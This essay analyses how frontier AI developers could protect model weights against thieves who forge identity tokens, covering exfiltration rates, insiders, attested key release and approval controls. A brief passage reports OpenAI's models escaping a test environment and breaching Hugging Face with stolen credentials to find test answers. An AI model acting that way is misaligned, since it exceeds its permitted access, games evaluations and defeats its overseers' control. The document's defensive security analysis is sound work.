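Anthropic aimed ASL-3 lower, mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. The company's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, did cover state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded novel attack chains and insiders who are sophisticated or compromised by a state. By that standard, a theft like Storm-0558's would have been out of scope. This is not a criticism of the controls, but it means ASL-3 is not evidence that a developer could withstand such a group.

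RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, applies five similar levels to them and lists 44 ways to steal them. RAND says that most leading developers might already follow the measures at the lower levels. The US government's 2026 guidance on tokens is less specific to AI, and a private developer that chose to follow it would have to decide for itself which impact rating to give its weight store.

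### The intruders took mail and source code

A sceptic could argue that all three campaigns were ordinary espionage. The intruders read mail and documents, and Midnight Blizzard later accessed some of Microsoft's source code. In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached AI systems.

This is a fair objection to any claim that state groups have already used forged tokens to take weights, but a weaker reason to think that they couldn't. The intruders took mail because they wanted mail, and an identity provider's tokens can open any service that trusts them. The campaigns cannot show how much these groups want model weights, or whether they would risk exposing a rare capability to get them.

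Theft of mail and source code would also be serious for an AI developer. According to RAND's 2026 report, valuable techniques are scattered through source code, documentation and messages, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. A thief who read the mail of Harrow Labs' research managers might learn how to train a better model without accessing the weight store.

No one is publicly known to have stolen model weights by forging tokens. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, and neither leak is known to have involved forged tokens.

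The closest recent incident was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production database to look for the answers to a test. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The article describes no forged tokens or stolen weights.

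The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that wanted to use a model quietly would have no reason to publish it. RAND noted that most state hacking groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the most advanced attacks they knew about. The lack of known cases is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably have tried to sell or publish a stolen model.

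### Storage may not accept the same tokens as mail

A forged mail token should not open a file store that checks the token's audience and the key's scope. Storm-0558 got into government mail through a flaw in Exchange Online, and how much else its key could open was disputed. An attacker who repeated that attack against Harrow Labs might read every message about the model without reaching the weights. If the weights were in Amazon's cloud, a Microsoft mail token would not open the store, because access would require signed requests.

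This objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which one forged token gives access to everything. It matters much less when the intruder can act as an administrator. He does not need the store to accept a mail token, because he can give storage rights to an account or program he controls, and the identity provider will then issue a genuine token for storage. Midnight Blizzard did this with mailboxes. Reiner's forged assertions showed that Amazon's signed requests do not prevent it either.

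Separate storage credentials can also fail on their own. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public through an Azure access token that granted more access than they had intended. Reaching the data did not require forging credentials or breaking into an identity provider. The data included backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages.

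The objection therefore changes which failures matter most. Harrow Labs probably would not lose its weights through a mistake in one mail service, but it could if an attacker took over an administrator's identity or stole the signing key behind it.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

A leading model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a few thousand emails fit on a memory stick. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) acknowledges that this makes weights harder to steal than customer records, because the thief has to send so much data out of the data centre.

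How much harder depends on the speed of the connection. Suppose Harrow Labs' model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If Harrow Labs limits outgoing data to 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, copying takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

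Size therefore protects the weights only if something slows the copying enough that the thief is likely to be discovered before he finishes. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, or about 3.63 million seconds. A steady flow of about 2.2 megabits a second would copy the whole file in that time, so any higher cap on transfer speed would fail against a thief who had as long.

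The table gives the highest cap that would stop a thief from finishing, for three lengths of undetected access. The last two columns assume the thief needs only part of the file.

| Undetected access | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes | 0.1 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 13 megabits a second | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Six weeks | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Eight months, as in the SolarWinds campaign | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

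The 0.5-terabyte column is for a copy that stores each parameter in half a byte. RAND warned in 2024 that models still work reasonably well in this form, though the original is more precise. It expected thieves to find ways to shrink the weights further, and advised developers to assume that their effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, as in the last column.

Researchers disagree about whether part of a model is worth stealing. RAND thought that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because some models consist of partly separate sections. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. A developer should plan as if RAND is right, because setting a cap too low does less harm than setting it too high.

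RAND's yearly limits for SL3 and SL4 are stricter than any cap in the table. The looser limit, 5% a year, is 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model, or about 13,000 bits a second on average. At that rate, copying the full model would take 20 years, and copying the version a tenth the size would take two. No known intrusion in this history lasted two years.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts legitimate traffic. An average of 13 kilobits a second is roughly 260 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a store that only holds the weights but far too little for a data centre that answers questions from the public. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly, with some calling output limits an extremely useful tool that would barely affect normal work and others calling them ineffective and very harmful to it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tries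 to get around the problem by verifying a model's output, with the aim of lengthening the time needed for covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years.

A cap also has to hold after an attacker compromises the identity provider. If Harrow Labs' administrators can raise the cap through their ordinary accounts, a forger who signs in as one of them can do the same and cut the time needed to copy the weights from nine days to two hours. This is why it matters that RAND's SL4 cap is built into the hardware.

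The size objection is therefore correct for developers with a low cap that an administrator's token cannot change. Anthropic's limits may be of this kind, but nobody outside the company can tell without the figures or a description of who can change them.

### Insiders and other likelier routes

A spy might find it easier to pay an employee than to steal a signing key. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND's report calls them one of the biggest for a developer at SL2. The employee need not know whom he is helping, because a recruiter can pose as an activist who wants AI companies to be more open, or as a start-up that pays people to try its product. RAND also lists more mundane routes, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

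Many thieves don't want the weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Financial Times story, says that Google's researchers found stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer blocked the account. Other groups, in one case a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States, break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense. Either method is much simpler than stealing a terabyte of weights for someone who only wants to use a good model. The weights appeal to a smaller group, mostly people who want a model that nobody can monitor or switch off, or who want to study how it was built.

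Defending against token forgery matters even though it is probably not the most likely way to lose model weights. RAND warned that investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

The two risks also overlap more than the objection suggests. The weight store cannot distinguish a forger using Priya's name from Priya, so a measure that stops her from copying the file will often stop him too. RAND made this point about attackers who pose as insiders, and at SL3 it proposed that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit all authorised access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A shorter list leaves a recruiter fewer people to approach, but it does less against a forger with administrator rights, who can add a name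 to it.

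## Controls that hold when the identity provider fails

A check is independent of the identity provider if it still blocks an intruder who has a valid token. The intruder may have forged the token with a stolen signing key, or taken control of a program to which the provider issues genuine tokens. To test a control, Harrow Labs can suppose that an intruder has a valid token for any employee, administrator or program, and ask what else he would need to read the weights. If he would need nothing else, the control depends on the identity provider, however many steps honest staff go through.

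The control's settings must also be protected against forged sign-ins, because a forger who can sign in as an administrator can delete a network rule or raise a traffic cap.

### An approval tool behind the same sign-in

If Harrow Labs' approval tool recognises Priya and her manager, Tomas, by tokens from the company's identity provider, a forger with that provider's signing key can file a request as Priya and approve it as Tomas a minute later. The tool's log will show a normal request from Priya and a normal approval from Tomas.

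Real products can have this dependence. AWS (2025) introduced Multi-party approval for a type of locked backup, so that a customer can recover its data with the agreement of several people even if an intruder controls its ordinary accounts. AWS says that on first set-up the feature attaches to the customer's existing IAM Identity Center, the Amazon service that the customer's staff use to sign in. Customers can connect Identity Center to an outside identity provider, and an intruder who got in with that provider's key may be able to forge the approvals too.

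AWS (2026) later added a six-digit code, which it emails to the approver's registered address in Identity Center. The code stops a forger who cannot read the approver's mail. If the mail service trusts the same identity provider, however, the forger can open the message. The intruders read mail in all three espionage campaigns.

For recovery, AWS describes a safer arrangement in which the customer creates a separate organisation with its own Identity Center for the approvers. This removes the dependence on the usual identity provider, as long as nobody connects the new Identity Center to it. The approvers still need working accounts there. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* notes that people with deleted or disabled accounts cannot respond to requests, so an intruder who controlled the new directory could block a recovery without forging anything.

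Approvers' computers may also share a weakness. Google warned in 2020 engineering guidance that if everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations, an attacker who compromises one can probably compromise several. It suggested approving requests on a separate platform, such as a hardened phone. This protects Harrow Labs only if the phones' administrators do not sign in through the failed identity provider.

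Tomas's approval does not depend on the identity provider if he signs the request with a hardware key and the system that controls access to the weights checks his signature against its own list of public keys.

### Seven controls against three failures

The table applies when Harrow Labs keeps its weights encrypted in a cloud provider's storage and an intruder cannot use an administrator's token to change a control's settings. Attested hardware is a machine that can prove what software it is running. A root of trust is the key or device that a system's other checks rely on.

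| Control | A thief has Harrow Labs' own signing key | A thief has the cloud provider's signing key | An intruder controls an over-privileged application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sign-in keys | Fails: he skips the sign-in | Fails: he skips the sign-in | Fails: programs do not use them |
| Network and device conditions enforced by the storage service | Holds unless he works from an approved machine | Holds unless he works from an approved machine | Holds if he uses the program's credential elsewhere, fails if he is on the program's own machine |
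| Decryption keys under separate administrators and a separate root of trust | Holds: the key service does not accept Harrow Labs' tokens | Holds only if the key service is outside that provider's control | Holds unless the application may decrypt |
| Second-person approval verified outside the provider | Holds: he cannot make the second person's signature | Holds: he cannot make the second person's signature | Holds for reads that need approval, fails if the program may read unattended |
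| Decryption released only to attested hardware | Holds: a token does not prove what a machine is running | Holds only if the key service is outside that provider's control | Partly holds: a copied credential is not enough, but a flaw in the approved program may be |
| Outbound traffic limits | Partly hold: they slow the copying | Partly hold: they slow the copying | Partly hold: they slow the copying |
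| Removal of standing application rights | Fails: he can impersonate people | Fails: he can impersonate people | Holds unless the application can grant itself new rights |

Hardware sign-in keys don't protect against any of the failures in the table, but they are still worth having because they stop guessed passwords and most fake sign-in pages from working. Removing standing rights helps only with the kind of failure that Midnight Blizzard exploited.

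Device conditions work only if the storage service checks the device itself, for example by asking for a certificate from a separate issuer. Many systems instead record in the token that the user has an approved laptop, and anyone who can forge the token can forge that record too. A cap on outbound traffic from Harrow Labs' own network does not stop a thief who can download the file straight from the cloud store to his own computer.

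People and programs need different controls. Tomas can approve Priya's request, but he cannot approve every start of the serving program, which may happen at any hour. For programs that must read the weights unattended, attested hardware is the closest substitute for a second person, because the key service can at least check which software is requesting the key.

Most of the cells marked "holds" would change if an administrator's token could alter the control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example. A developer encrypts its weights with a key in Amazon's key service, and an intruder takes over the developer's Amazon administrator account. He finds the encrypted file and its key, edits the key's policy to give himself permission to use it, and decrypts the weights.

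### How attested key release works

Attested key release checks what software is requesting a key and on what machine, instead of who is requesting it. The machine uses confidential computing, which gives it a protected area called a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, special hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software, then signs the list of fingerprints to produce an attestation document. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange as follows.

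1. The protected program fetches the encrypted weights. It cannot read them yet.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation document that includes the temporary public key.
3. It sends the document to the key service, the system that holds the decryption key.
4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the programs that it allows to decrypt.
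5. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program uses its temporary private key to recover the decryption key and open the weights.

Someone who intercepts the reply in step 5 gains nothing, because the temporary private key never leaves the protected area.

An attestation document is a signed statement, much like a token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a thief who stole its signing key could forge the document. Requiring attestation still helps because a thief with an identity provider's key also needs a second key from a different system.

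The benefit also depends on where the key service runs.

| Location | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud host's own key service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | Whoever takes over the developer's cloud account, or the host, can gain the right to decrypt |
| A machine that the developer runs | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit its rules | The developer must build it, guard its keys and secure its connection to the cloud |
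| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves | It is as hard to build, and some protected areas have no permanent storage for the key |

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the last of these. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when somebody needs to load the weights.

Approved software can still leak. If an intruder tampers with the system that builds the approved program, the key service will accept the tampered version as genuine. Harrow Labs must also withdraw approval from old versions, or an intruder could run one with a known flaw and receive the key. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's chips also do not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, a physical attack, or side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing.

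### One read of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Harrow Labs keeps checkpoint 40 encrypted in cloud storage, which accepts requests only from the research cluster. It keeps the decryption key in a key service on its own hardware in another building. The key service's two administrators have no rights in the cloud tenant, and they sign in with hardware keys registered directly with the service. Network equipment caps traffic leaving the cluster.

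1. Priya signs in through the identity provider and asks to test checkpoint 40 for four hours. She signs the request with her hardware key, and the signature covers the checkpoint, the test program and the time limit.
2. Tomas reads the request on a phone that Harrow Labs manages separately from its laptops. He was expecting it, and he signs it with his own hardware key.
3. A machine in the cluster starts the test program and presents a token to the cloud store. The store checks the token and the network, and sends the encrypted file.
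4. The machine sends the key service its attestation document and the signed request. The key service checks both people's signatures against its own list and the program against the approved fingerprints, then releases the key.
5. The program decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory, runs the tests and sends Priya the scores, which are tiny compared with the weights.
6. After four hours the program erases the weights and the key, and the key service will not release the key again without a new request.

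The identity provider takes part only in steps 1 and 3, and neither step decrypts anything.

A thief has Harrow Labs' signing key. He forges a token in Priya's name and requests checkpoint 40 from abroad, but the store refuses because he is outside the cluster. He then forges an administrator's token, removes the network rule and downloads the encrypted file. He cannot get past step 4, because the key service accepts no tokens and he cannot produce either signature or a valid attestation document. He could keep the file and hope to decrypt it years later. He could also delete the checkpoint, so Harrow Labs needs a backup that the administrator's token cannot erase.

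**A thief has the cloud provider's signing key.** The read fails at the same point, but only because the key service is outside the provider's cloud. If Harrow Labs had used the provider's own key service, the thief could have forged a token for whichever administrator sets that service's rules, so giving the job to separate administrators would not have helped. Harrow Labs cannot replace the provider's signing key, but it can take its own key service offline until the provider does.

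An intruder who takes over an over-privileged application, such as a storage-cost reporting tool with permission to read every file, can copy the encrypted checkpoint from inside the cluster but cannot decrypt it.

The serving program is harder to protect because the key service must give it the finished model's key without Tomas's approval. An intruder who copies the program's credential cannot decrypt the model on his own machine, and if he alters the program, its fingerprint changes. But if he finds a flaw in the approved program, he may be able to read the weights from inside the protected area. Only the outbound limit would then slow him down. At the 10 megabits a second used earlier, copying a terabyte would take about nine days, so Harrow Labs would have that long to notice.

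### Slower work, lock-outs and more keys

Controls like these slow research. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its research systems, and its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold until staff could move them to the stricter environment. OpenAI was mainly containing its own models, but the work included network isolation and fewer standing access rights, which a defence against spies would also need.

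Second-person approval takes up approvers' time and may become a formality. If 20 people at Harrow Labs need the weights twice a day and each approval takes five minutes, the approvers together spend more than three hours a day on it. Google warns that engineers may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or senior colleague. It recommends letting them refer an approval to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently.

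Busy teams ask for exceptions to security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) called exceptions vital in some cases, provided that other controls made up for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its next steps. An exception left in place after its project ends can be forgotten and later exploited, as an old application can.

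An independent check can also lock out the people it serves. If the key service breaks down, Harrow Labs cannot start new machines to answer customers, and if Tomas is ill, Priya has to wait. Organisations therefore keep emergency accounts that bypass the normal system. Under Google's guidance, only a small operations team has these accounts, and they work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. Every use should be closely monitored, and the accounts should be tested regularly. They must work without the identity provider, since it may be what has failed, so a thief who obtains one does not need to forge a token. Requiring two people to use an account together would reduce that risk.

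Each independent check also adds keys to guard. If Harrow Labs loses the only copy of its decryption key, it loses the weights, but every backup is another copy an attacker could steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building a secure key service and checking attestation documents correctly may both be hard. An in-house service built in a hurry could be weaker than the one the cloud host sells.

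O'Reilly's *Identity and Access Management*, a chapter on cloud security, advises customers to rely fully on their cloud provider and avoid adding other parties, since they already have to trust the provider. It accepts that a complete compromise of the provider would also compromise the customer's data. This is sensible advice for most companies, but the theft of a signing key is not a complete compromise. Storm-0558 could open mailboxes with its forged tokens, yet nothing in the public record suggests that it controlled Microsoft's servers. A key service that did not accept Microsoft's tokens would have withstood that attack.

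### The cloud host's power over its hardware

A cloud host is harder to stop if it wants a customer's weights or if an intelligence service has recruited members of its staff. *Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, says the infrastructure provider can read anything in a machine's memory unless the machine uses confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if the decryption key is in the host's key service, the host could bypass the policy that protects the key.

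Attested hardware limits this power but does not end it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explained that methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so the company would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, concluded that customers who want protection from the host itself must be able to inspect the virtual machine's code or bring their own software to run virtual machines.

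A developer that sees its host as a threat should therefore own the hardware for its most sensitive models, though few can afford to do this at full scale. If a developer mainly worries that the host's signing key will be stolen, attested hardware and an outside key service are enough to stop an attacker with a forged token from decrypting the weights.

### Running an identity provider or using a host's

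The SolarWinds campaign is the best argument against running one's own identity provider, because the intruders copied signing keys from AD FS servers in the victims' networks. Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the NIST guidance on tokens finalized in September 2026, says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with. A smaller developer may lack the specialists that a large host has to guard its keys.

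Storm-0558 supports the other side, because its victims had trusted a specialist that lost the key, and they could not replace it themselves.

Running AD FS would not have protected Storm-0558's victims. After Microsoft's cloud accepts an assertion from a customer's AD FS server, it issues its own tokens for mail and storage, and Storm-0558 forged tokens of the kind Microsoft issues. A developer that runs its own identity provider but keeps its weights in a host's storage can therefore lose control of them if an attacker steals either its own signing key or the host's. Running its own provider protects the developer from a failure of the host's identity system only if the system that guards the weights rejects the host's tokens.

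Most developers would probably do better to use a large host for everyday sign-in and run only the key service themselves. A company's identity provider has to handle every employee and application, but a key service for weights may need to recognise only a few dozen people and a handful of approved programs. The key service is therefore much easier to guard, and staff can still read their mail when it fails. Building it well takes capable engineers, and a company without them would be safer using the host's key service with strict limits on who can edit its policy.

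### What developers say they use

Developers describe second-person approval more clearly than any other control. In 2025, Anthropic employees who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic expected this to make the compromise of "any one user account" less likely to expose the weights, but a stolen signing key compromises every account at once.

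OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logging. It does not specify who controls the decryption keys or how the approvers prove their identity. In a 2024 account of its research systems, OpenAI described using Microsoft's Entra ID for identity, Microsoft's Azure cloud to authorise access to weight storage, and an internal service called AccessManager to handle approvals. If AccessManager recognised approvers by Entra ID tokens, a thief with the right Microsoft signing key might have forged both the request and the approvals. OpenAI may have changed this since. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, said that its identity systems protected weights across several clouds.

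Anthropic says it uses hardware sign-in keys, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI does too. Both companies also restrict outgoing traffic. In 2025 Anthropic expected its bandwidth limits to eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. OpenAI's framework restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had designed its network so that one compromised program could not by itself open a way to the internet, and that it had reduced standing access rights, but it gave no figures. A press report, Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns*, described OpenAI's introduction of offline servers but did not specify whether they hold weights.

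The cloud hosts sell several of these controls, and customers decide whether to use them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advises customers to keep separate accounts for their top administrators and to require two administrators to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to match its own controls, including approval before they deploy a model.

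Developers' public statements still described attested key release for weights as a proposal. In June 2025 Anthropic called its work early research and said it was too soon to predict what designs would result. It was also exploring key services run by independent parties, which would come closest to a separate root of trust. OpenAI proposed trusted computing for AI chips in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service the company already sells that runs on attested NVIDIA chips, but that service is meant to keep customers' prompts and answers private.
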